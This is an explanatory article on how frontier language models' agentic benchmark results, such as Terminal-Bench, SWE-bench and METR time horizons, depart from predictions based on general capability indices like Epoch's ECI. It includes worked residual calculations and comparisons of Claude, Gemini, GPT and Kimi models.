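# Frontier models whose agentic performance departs from what their general benchmark scores predict

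## What does it mean to do better or worse at agentic work than general scores predict?

Developers and independent testers measure large language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for deciding whether each result is good enough. A model that scores well in mathematics usually scores well in science and programming too, so one number per model predicts most of its other results fairly well. Some models nevertheless do clearly better or worse than that number suggests at agentic tasks, which a model completes over many steps by calling tools (running a command, opening a file, querying a database) and reacting to what they return. Fixing a bug in a code repository is the standard example. Anthropic's Claude models have a reputation for doing better at software engineering than their general scores predict, and some of Google's Gemini models have a reputation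 for doing worse.

Two models from the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, rank in opposite orders on a test of hard questions and a test of agentic work. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced Kimi as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 68% for Opus and 37% for Kimi. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model has to complete tasks at a computer's command line, Kimi scored 67%, the highest of all the models the firm had tested. Opus scored 59.6% in the firm's runs, according to the comparison that Google DeepMind publishes for its Gemini 4 models.

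Kimi's surprising result is on one agentic test, which doesn't establish that it is good at agentic work in general. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so 7 points is about five tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific research tasks in the same kind of environment, Kimi scored 34% and Opus 59%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to open-source software on whether a maintainer would accept them, Opus scored 46% and the best open-weight model, which was not Kimi, scored 28%. Anyone who calls a model better at agentic work than predicted has to specify the kind of work and what the prediction was based on.

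### Question-answering tests and agentic tests

GPQA Diamond is a typical question-answering test, with multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require graduate training. The model reads a question, reasons about it and picks an answer, which ends the task. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its general index in September because the leading models had saturated it, scoring too close to the top to be told apart. HLE-Diamond is harder and has open answers instead of options, but the format is otherwise much the same. The model gets one attempt and no tools, and a second language model checks whether its answer matches the reference.

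An agentic test needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes back results and ends the run. The harness sends the model a description of the task, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, usually on an isolated machine, and sends back the output. The model reads the output and makes its next call, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished or runs out of turns. The full record of messages, tool calls and results from one attempt is called a trajectory, and it can run to hundreds of steps.

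The details of a harness can affect how well a model does at agentic work. For its AA-Briefcase test, in which models work through simulated business projects with thousands of source files, Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup. It provides a tool for running code on a machine with no internet connection and allows up to 500 turns per task. Each command starts afresh, so a model that moves to another folder in one call and assumes it is still there in the next will work in the wrong place without any warning. Stirrup cuts off any command after 20 minutes. To submit its work, the model must call a "finish" tool with a list of files, and the graders see only the files on that list. Another tool lets the model give up. A model that has all the relevant knowledge can therefore still fail in ways that are not possible on GPQA Diamond. It can save a report under the wrong name, keep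 retrying a download that can never succeed, or abandon a task it could have done.

The agentic tests that come up most often differ a good deal among themselves.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (question-answering, for comparison) | Picks an answer to a graduate-level science question | The correct option |
| SWE-bench Pro | Edits the code of a real software project to fix a problem or add a feature | The project's tests pass |
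| Terminal-Bench | Carries out a job at the command line | The task's own test suite passes |
| tau2-Bench | Serves a simulated customer, using a company's tools and following its rules | The customer's problem ends up solved, as the state of the simulated systems shows |
| METR's task suite | Solves problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity | An automatic scoring rule for each task |

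A model can do well on one agentic benchmark and not on another. In figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers' documents, Claude Opus 4.8 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro by 69.2% to 58.6%, but scored slightly lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 82.7% to 83.4%. The GPT-5.5 figure on Terminal-Bench is marked "with Codex CLI", which is OpenAI's own harness. A published agentic score nearly always reflects both the model and its harness, and some testers report the two together. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), for instance, Gemini 4 Neon scores 59 on an index of coding agents and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 58, but Gemini ran in Google's Antigravity and Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code.

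METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, converts agentic success rates into a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

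This figure measures difficulty in human working time, not how long a model can work unattended or how long it needs for a task, as people often assume. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite has too few tasks of that length.

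### Base models and post-training

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but doesn't reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Post-training then shapes its behavior. The model learns to imitate good examples, and in reinforcement learning it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Agentic post-training applies the same methods to multi-step tasks with tools. The model imitates successful trajectories or is rewarded for succeeding at the tasks.

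*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July. Moonshot says the new model received substantially more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task at once (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Two models can evidently share a base and still differ in what they do well, so post-training is an obvious possible cause when a model's profile is uneven. However, a description of the training cannot show what produced Kimi's command-line score.

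### One number for many benchmarks

A summary score is useful only because results on different benchmarks are correlated. A model that beats another on one test usually beats it on most others, and a single statistical dimension, called the general capability factor, accounts for most of the differences between models. The idea is old in intelligence testing, where people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the rest. The research group Epoch AI likens its index of model capability to an IQ test.

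The easy way to get a general score is to average benchmark results. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with weights the firm chose. An average compares models fairly only if they were all run on the same benchmarks. But testers replace a benchmark once the best models all score close to 100%, so old and new models end up with few benchmarks in common.

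The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* lays it out, each model has one capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the three combine in a single formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score approaches 100% for more capable models and zero for less capable ones, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on one with a slope of 0.08.

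Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the models' benchmark scores and not their developers, release dates or computing budgets. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on the index and GPT-5 is at 150. Only the differences between index values are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

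A single general score cannot show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Epoch concedes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This unevenness appears in the gaps between a model's actual benchmark results and the results its general score predicts.

### Residuals

A residual is a model's observed agentic result minus the result that its general scores predict, so a positive residual means the model did better than predicted. The most direct version, measured in percentage points, is the model's actual score on a benchmark minus the score that the formula predicts from the model's ECI and the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

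Epoch gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If it actually scored 70% and 83%, its residual would be 11 percentage points on both. The same arithmetic applies to any test.

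These two results are less alike than they look. Running the formula backwards gives the capability that a score implies:

implied capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

A score of 70% on the shallow benchmark implies a capability of about 156, and 83% on the steep one implies about 153. The same gap of 11 percentage points therefore amounts to six points of capability on the shallow benchmark and three on the steep one. By the rule of thumb Epoch gave when it launched the index, six points would more than double a model's time horizon, while three would lengthen it by about half. A table that ranks models by percentage points above or below prediction, across benchmarks with different slopes, treats these gaps as equal.

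Overperformance is also hard to measure when the predicted score is near the ceiling. A model at ECI 165 has an expected score of about 98% on the steep benchmark, so it can beat the prediction by at most about 2 points, however good it is at the tasks.

A residual of 11 points is not necessarily large. Epoch's statistical model allows for scatter around the expected score, which varies by benchmark and is greatest in the middle of the range. Under Epoch's starting assumption for a typical benchmark, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, just under 10 at 59% and about 9 at 72%. Each result would thus be not much more than one standard deviation from its prediction, and such results are common. Several residuals this large in the same direction on different agentic tests would be harder to dismiss.

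Epoch also publishes a version of the index that pools the benchmarks of one field and stays on the capability scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the model's capability, using only its scores in, say, software engineering. The new estimate is the capability that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. If the two benchmarks above made up a whole field, the estimate would be about 154, leaving aside some small adjustments. It is closer to 153 than to 156 because a steep benchmark constrains the estimate more tightly. Subtracting the general ECI of 150 leaves a residual of 4 points. In Epoch's own example, a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 performs on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model at 160, and less well elsewhere.

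Epoch offers these figures only for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, so software engineering has to stand in for agentic work, although results for computer use or customer service may be quite different. A figure can also be based on as few as two benchmarks in a field. Epoch calculates its uncertainty intervals partly by resampling a model's results within the field, and two results can produce only three different samples.

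Other researchers apply principal component analysis to a table of models and their benchmark scores, without predicting the result of any particular test. The first component is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, and is normally the general capability factor. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining differences while being uncorrelated with the first. A model's position on this second component shows whether it does relatively better on the benchmarks with positive weights or on those with negative weights. This difference may have nothing to do with agentic work, so the researcher has to interpret it by looking at which benchmarks have the largest weights. Epoch has found a second component on which Claude models stand out.

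### Predicted from what, and compared with whom

Any residual depends on the predictor. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gave the model 55 points on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, 3 points behind the leader. On 27 October the firm replaced three of the index's evaluations, upgraded others and changed the weights. The same model scored 46 on the new version, 12 points behind the leader. Its 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 looks like a large positive residual against the new index, but against the old one it looks like the good command-line performance expected of one of the strongest models.

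A general index that includes agentic tests hides part of the departure it is used to measure. Five of the nine evaluations in the new index are plainly agentic, and they carry 60% of its weight. If a model scores 10 points higher on those five than on the other four, its index score is six points above its average on the other four, so its agentic average exceeds its index by only four points. Comparing a software-engineering ECI with the general ECI has the same problem, because the software-engineering benchmarks are a subset of those used for the general ECI. Researchers can avoid the overlap by predicting only from tests that involve no agentic work. A related problem is that a model's own odd results can pull the prediction towards them. Held-out prediction prevents this by fitting the formula only on other models.

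A model can improve on a general index without improving at agentic work. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index but the same on its index of coding agents. The newer model is therefore worse at coding-agent work relative to its general score, even though its coding-agent score did not fall.

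The results depend just as much on the choice of models, because Epoch fits its index to all models at once, and a model's value can shift when others are added even if its own scores don't change. Epoch's domain-specific scales, like the general one, fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the residuals of these two models are zero by construction and all other residuals are relative to theirs. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering for its general level, the figures cannot show it and will make comparable models look more ordinary than they are. The scaling also forces each field to advance at the same overall pace as the general index, so an improvement in software engineering shared by all developers would not register as a departure for any of them.

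## How closely do general benchmarks predict agentic performance?

General benchmarks predict agentic performance fairly well when models differ widely in overall ability, but less reliably when models are similar in strength. Claims that a model is unusually good or bad at agentic work mostly come from comparing models of similar strength, so a high correlation across all models is a poor guide to how surprising it is when one departs from its predicted performance.

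### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared every pair among 15 benchmarks, which it chose so that any two had at least five tested models in common. For each pair it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, these medians mean that two models rank in the same order on both benchmarks about 80% of the time when the benchmarks share a category and about 75% of the time when they don't.

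Agentic work was not one of the categories, so the median correlation of 0.68 doesn't measure how well other tests predict agentic ones. The ECI's median correlation with the individual benchmarks was higher, at 0.90, but the index is calculated from those benchmarks, so some of the correlation is automatic. The lowest correlation between the ECI and a benchmark was 0.46.

These correlations also depend on which models are compared, as Epoch AI warns. The results for METR's time horizon, an agentic measure, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlation. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the set, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking may well differ from those of other tests. In its newsletter, Epoch AI cites METR's time horizon as a benchmark on which current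 models differ despite its high correlations.

A standard formula estimates the size of the effect. Suppose two benchmarks have a Pearson correlation of 0.9 across models of all ages, and recent models' scores on the first benchmark are spread only a third as widely. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation among recent models alone is 0.57, although the relationship between the two benchmarks hasn't changed.

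Small samples are also a problem. Two unrelated benchmarks with only five models in common would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable, but the correlation for any one pair may be misleading.

### One factor for 156 models

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis of Artificial Analysis' scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but captures only the variation that the benchmarks share. They kept the only factor that passed a comparison with random data, and it accounted for 75% of the variance.

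A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. Two of the ten benchmarks are agentic.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
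| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
| **Terminal-Bench** | **Agentic: command-line jobs** | **0.834** | **70%** |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 0.825 | 68% |
| **tau2-Bench** | **Agentic: customer service with tools** | **0.818** | **67%** |
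| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 | 59% |

The agentic tests have slightly lower loadings than the average benchmark, but a multiple-choice test falls between them, and a question-answering test has the lowest loading. On this evidence, agentic tests do not form a separate group. However, such a group would have been hard to detect with only two agentic tests, since analysts usually want at least three tests before they trust a separate factor.

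Even when a factor explains 70% of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores, individual models can score far from what it predicts. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so knowing a model's exact position on the factor would reduce the uncertainty about its score by only 45%. If Terminal-Bench scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the residuals would have a standard deviation of about 8. Part of that is measurement noise, but a set of 156 models has to include many that are far from the frontier, and such a wide range makes the factor look more predictive than it would be among the leading models.

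Other factor analyses have found a strong general dimension, but they disagree about what other factors exist. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises two early ones. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models, and in 2024 Ilić and Gignac, with a much larger collection, found one factor that loaded heavily on every test and another for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a single component that explains 90% of the variance, but from only five benchmarks, including MMLU (knowledge questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems). The percentage depends heavily on the choice of tests.

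### Predicting agentic scores from 100 short questions

Held-out prediction is a more demanding test. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) applied it in *PACE* to 14 models from 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5. A full agentic evaluation can cost thousands of dollars, so they wanted a cheap substitute made of questions that a model answers in a single response.

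They started with 19 benchmarks that they classed as non-agentic, containing almost 60,000 items in all. The agentic scores came from four benchmarks, all run in the same harness, OpenHands. For each of the four, the procedure was as follows:

1. Set one of the 14 models aside.
2. For every item, calculate the rank correlation between the other 13 models' results on it and their agentic scores. A strong negative correlation counts as much as a strong positive one.
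3. Select 100 items. Some have the strongest correlations. For the rest, multiply the strength of the correlation by a measure of how much the item contributes to the main patterns of difference between models, and take the highest products.
4. Fit one regression for each of these two groups, turning results on the items into a predicted agentic score, and blend the two predictions.
5. Predict the score of the model that was set aside, and compare it with the actual score.

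Repeating this for each model in turn gives 14 held-out predictions per benchmark.

An agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a model's score depends slightly on which tasks were chosen. To account for this, Song and colleagues drew many random samples of the tasks, recalculated the models' scores on each sample, and fitted the regression to the scores from all the samples together.

| Agentic benchmark | What the model does | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
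|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions by browsing and using tools | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs in Python projects | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs whose reports include images | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose a reported bug | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

Short questions provide a good deal of information about agentic performance. Predictions from just 25 items had an average error of 4.0 points and a rank correlation of 0.83. These results may slightly overstate the accuracy because Song and colleagues also used held-out models to tune the blend of the two predictions, and 14 models is a small sample.

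### How much better is this than guessing the average?

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table, 2.09 points, but also the lowest rank correlation. This may be because the models' scores are so close together that any sensible guess would be within a few points.

The comparison methods in the same paper suggest that they were. One of them, the lasso, is a common form of regression that selects its own items. When fitted to all 14 models, it reproduced their SWE-bench Verified scores perfectly. For models left out of the fit, its rank correlation was only 0.15, so it could barely distinguish better models from worse ones. Yet its average error was 2.82 points, less than a point above PACE's. Similarly, removing PACE's resampling step lowered its rank correlation from 0.67 to 0.39 but raised its error only to 2.75 points.

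PACE's correlations also limit how much it can improve on guessing the average. On SWE-bench Verified, the ordinary correlation between its predicted and actual scores was 0.61, so the root-mean-square error of its predictions is at least √(1 − 0.61²), or 0.79, times the standard deviation of the actual scores. Guessing the 14-model average every time would give an error equal to that standard deviation, so PACE can reduce the error by about a fifth at most. On the other three benchmarks, where the correlations were 0.78 to 0.80, the limit is about 40%.

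The leading models scored close together in another harness. In February 2026 the software developer Simon Willison reported results from the SWE-bench website, which uses the same system prompt for every model. Eight leading models, several of them also in PACE, scored between 71.4% and 76.8%. Predicting each model's score as the average of the other seven gives an average error of 2.0 points. An error of 2 points on SWE-bench Verified is therefore unimpressive, though PACE could still be useful there, because its 14 models' scores may well have been more spread out than these eight.

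PACE's predictions for GAIA and SWT-Bench are in some ways more impressive despite their larger errors, because they rank the models better. When OpenHands launched the index of agentic benchmarks from which PACE takes its scores, it noted only a small gap between the top models on SWE-bench Verified but much clearer differences across the whole index. Three months later, Michelini and Neubig's *The OpenHands Index* similarly found that many models did well at fixing Python bugs, but fewer did well at writing tests or building large applications. In a June 2026 snapshot of the index on Hugging Face, six of PACE's models had averages from 49.2 to 66.7 across five agentic benchmarks.

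### What the selected items measure

One of the 19 supposedly non-agentic benchmarks is BFCL, which tests tool calling, the ability to produce the right call to a software function. A single call is far from a hundred-step trajectory, but tool calling is one of the skills that separate agentic work from question answering. Tool-calling items made up 11 of the 100 items selected for GAIA, 12 for SWE-bench Verified and 7 for SWE-bench Multimodal. The prediction evidently does not depend on them, because the 100 items selected for SWT-Bench included none, and PACE ranked models as well on that benchmark as on any other.

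The items selected to predict SWE-bench Verified are odder. That benchmark involves only text, but 63 of the 100 items came from two benchmarks with pictures, one of visual puzzles and one of web pages. Song and colleagues suggest that these items separate frontier models most sharply, whereas most of the models can already handle the ordinary programming items. That is plausible, but chance may also play a part. For 13 models there are only 8,192 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so among almost 60,000 items some are likely to match the agentic ranking by accident. Testing on held-out models exposes accidental matches, because they don't help predict a new model's score. Even so, the list of selected items is weak evidence about which skills agentic work requires.

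PACE's predictions might also reflect which developer made a model. Eleven of the 14 models share a developer with at least one other model in the set. When Claude Opus 4.6 is held out, for example, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are still among the other 13. If Claude models share a pattern of answers on visual puzzles and are also good at agentic work, the regression can use the puzzle answers to predict agentic performance, even if the two kinds of task have nothing else in common. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once would test this. If all Claude models departed from their general scores in the same way, PACE could predict that departure, and it would not show up as an error.

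### Scores before and after post-training

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. They asked whether developers can tell, before post-training, how good an agent a base model will become. For 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, they collected the base models' scores on general benchmarks and the finished models' scores on agentic ones. The general benchmarks included MMLU, EvalPlus (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The agentic ones were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and two parts of tau2-Bench.

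The correlations between general benchmark scores and agentic performance were weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5's base model scored below 80 on GSM8K, while the base models of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92. The three finished models still did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

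These results are too uncertain to show that general ability is bad for agents. With 12 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.57, and some comparisons had fewer than 12 models because developers had not published every score. Most of the models also scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, a range too narrow to distinguish them well or to predict much about their performance on other tasks.

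Qin and colleagues then built a test that base models can take. They turned successful trajectories into questions, such as which plan should come next or what command to run, and had the base models choose an answer or complete the text. Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified. Base models therefore seem to differ in ways that affect agentic work but that MMLU doesn't measure. However, part of the improvement may come from a change in which models were compared. Four models in the first analysis, LongCat-Flash, Seed-1.6-Thinking and two Qwen3 models, are missing from the second because their base models were not public.

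### Why PACE succeeds where MMLU fails

PACE and APTBench can both be right, because they make different predictions. PACE uses individual items selected for their connection with agentic scores, and it counts an item as useful even if better agents tend to get it wrong. A whole benchmark like MMLU weights all its questions equally, including the many that every strong model answers correctly. PACE shows that answers to short questions contain information about agentic skill, but it does not follow that a model's overall level on such questions predicts its agentic results equally well. People usually mean the overall level when they say that a model does better at agentic work than its general scores suggest.

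PACE and APTBench also test models at different stages. PACE uses finished models for both the short questions and the agentic tasks, whereas APTBench uses scores from before post-training to predict agentic results after it. Two base models with the same MMLU score can go through very different post-training, and any effect this has on their agentic skill weakens the correlation. In PACE, the same post-training has already shaped the answers to the short questions.

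PACE also measures agentic performance more uniformly, using the OpenHands harness for every score. Qin and colleagues took their scores from developers' technical reports and model cards. They matched harnesses where they could, but not in every case, and the harness alone can change a score.

It is hard to tell how much each difference contributes, but whole benchmarks can predict agentic performance. In the factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, the loadings imply a correlation of about 0.79 between GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench. That analysis used whole benchmarks and mostly finished models, but its models varied much more in ability than the 12 in APTBench.

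The link between general and agentic scores is often weaker in studies of fewer models, even after post-training. General scores predicted agentic results less well in a study of banking agents. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models on tests of long-document understanding and on agentic tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and found consistently weak correlations. Its method understates the correlations because it correlates the sizes of the gaps between pairs of models and ignores which model is ahead. For normally distributed scores, this would reduce an ordinary correlation of 0.7 to about 0.45.

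## Which models depart from the prediction, and by how much?

Claude models tend to score a few ECI points higher in software engineering than overall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had less than half the time horizon its general score implied. Several Chinese open-weight models do worse on agentic tests than on science questions, but the size of the gap depends on which American model is used for comparison. Many of these gaps are no bigger than the uncertainty in a single measurement.

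### Claude in software engineering and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, had a higher ECI for software engineering than their general ECI, and a lower one for mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both had a mathematics ECI within 1 point of their general ECI, while earlier models had larger gaps.

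Poor mathematics scores lower a model's general ECI, which makes its software engineering look strong by comparison even if it is only average. This could explain part of the excess in older Claude models. It can't explain much of the excess in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are relatively stronger at mathematics, so if their general ECI is lower than their software-engineering ECI, they must be doing worse somewhere other than mathematics.

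Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same general ECI but very different profiles, according to the benchmark results in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| General ECI | 156 | 156 |
| MirrorCode (software engineering) | 33% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 79% | 76% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 27% | 27% |
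| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 47% | 74% |
| Chess puzzles | 21% | 51% |

Gemini knows many more facts and is much better at chess puzzles. To the extent that such tests count towards the ECI, they raise Gemini's general score and therefore its predicted agentic results. A model can thus fall short of its predicted agentic performance partly because it is unusually good at something else. Gemini 3.1 Pro also falls short on simulated banking tasks, so its weakness is not limited to coding.

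The two software-engineering tests give very different sizes for the gap. If MirrorCode's slope is between 0.08 and 0.21, the two example values used earlier, scores of 33% and 9% are 8 to 20 ECI points apart. The same calculation for SWE-bench Verified gives only 1 or 2 points. The software-engineering ECI is in effect an average over a few benchmarks, so it depends heavily on whether they include a test like MirrorCode.

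Newer models show the same pattern as older ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a general ECI of 164 and a software-engineering ECI of 167. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, the highest at the time, but only 164 in software engineering and a record 170 in mathematics. The software-engineering residuals are +3 for Fable 5.1 and −2 for Astra. Claude Opus 5 had matched Claude Fable 5 in software engineering despite a lower general ECI (159 to 161).

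Three ECI points are a modest but noticeable advantage. In the middle of a benchmark's range, each ECI point raises the score by about a quarter of the benchmark's slope, so three points add 6 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and 16 on one with a slope of 0.21.

A general ECI is also uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. In figures from the end of 2025, Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. A 3-point excess in one model would therefore not mean much. An excess in most generations of Claude is harder to attribute to chance, though the generations are not independent evidence, because Epoch scores them using overlapping benchmarks and Anthropic may train them in similar ways.

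### Forecasts of METR's time horizons

A forecast is a stricter test than a comparison of two published indices. In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to forecast time horizons for three new models. The technology writer Eseandre Mordi reported forecasts of about 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In the relationship behind the forecasts, the ECI explained 92% of the variance in earlier models' time horizons (R² = 0.92). An Epoch comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* confirms that the index did not use METR's results at its launch, so the high figure is not circular.

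METR added Opus 4.5 to its results on 19 December, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is 1.85 times the forecast, or 0.9 doublings above it. Each doubling corresponds to 5 ECI points, so Opus 4.5 performed like a model with an ECI 4 to 5 points higher. However, METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the forecast.

GPT-5.2 also exceeded its forecast by 0.9 doublings, with a time horizon of 394 minutes according to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks by then, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent time horizons by 10 to 20%. Even after a cut of that size, GPT-5.2 would be 0.6 to 0.8 doublings above its forecast. A good part of Claude's apparent overperformance may therefore reflect a general tendency of the formula to underestimate new models. Gemini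 3 Pro's time horizon, however, was 18.5% (0.3 doublings) below the value that a later fit gave it.

Epoch AI has since revised the general scores as well, raising Opus 4.5's ECI from 150 to 152 and GPT-5.2's from 152 to 157, and lowering Gemini 3 Pro's from 154 to 153. At 5 points per doubling, these changes would raise the December forecast for Opus 4.5 from 2.6 to about 3.5 hours and the forecast for GPT-5.2 from 3.5 to about 7. Opus 4.5 would then be half a doubling above prediction and GPT-5.2 slightly below, so a revision to the general scores alone can halve a model's departure. The adjustment is crude, since Epoch revised other models' scores too and a new fit would have a different line.

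The size of the departure also depends on the success rate used to define the time horizon. In late 2025, Opus 4.5 had almost exactly the same ECI as GPT-5, but its 50% time horizon was more than twice as long, at 289 minutes to 137. METR's estimates of their 80% time horizons were much closer, at 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 25 for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 did unusually well on METR's long tasks but was no more reliable than its peers on short ones.

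### Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight other models

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case of underperformance. METR measured a time horizon of 39 minutes for it and 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, although their ECIs were only 0.6 points apart. Claude Opus 4, with an ECI 3 points lower than Gemini's, had a time horizon of 80 minutes.

The table covers nine of the 2025 models that have both an ECI in Epoch's end-of-2025 figures and a time horizon from METR's original set of tasks. Each model's predicted time horizon comes from a straight line fitted to the ECIs and log time horizons of the other eight. Other models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, also have both figures, and including them would shift the predictions.

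| Model | General ECI | Measured time horizon (minutes) | Predicted time horizon (minutes) | Residual (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 289 | 117 | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 80 | 55 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 68 | 49 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 113 | 96 | +0.2 |
| o4-mini | 144.9 | 78 | 80 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 110 | 113 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 92 | 104 | −0.2 |
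| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 | 175 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 39 | 106 | −1.4 |

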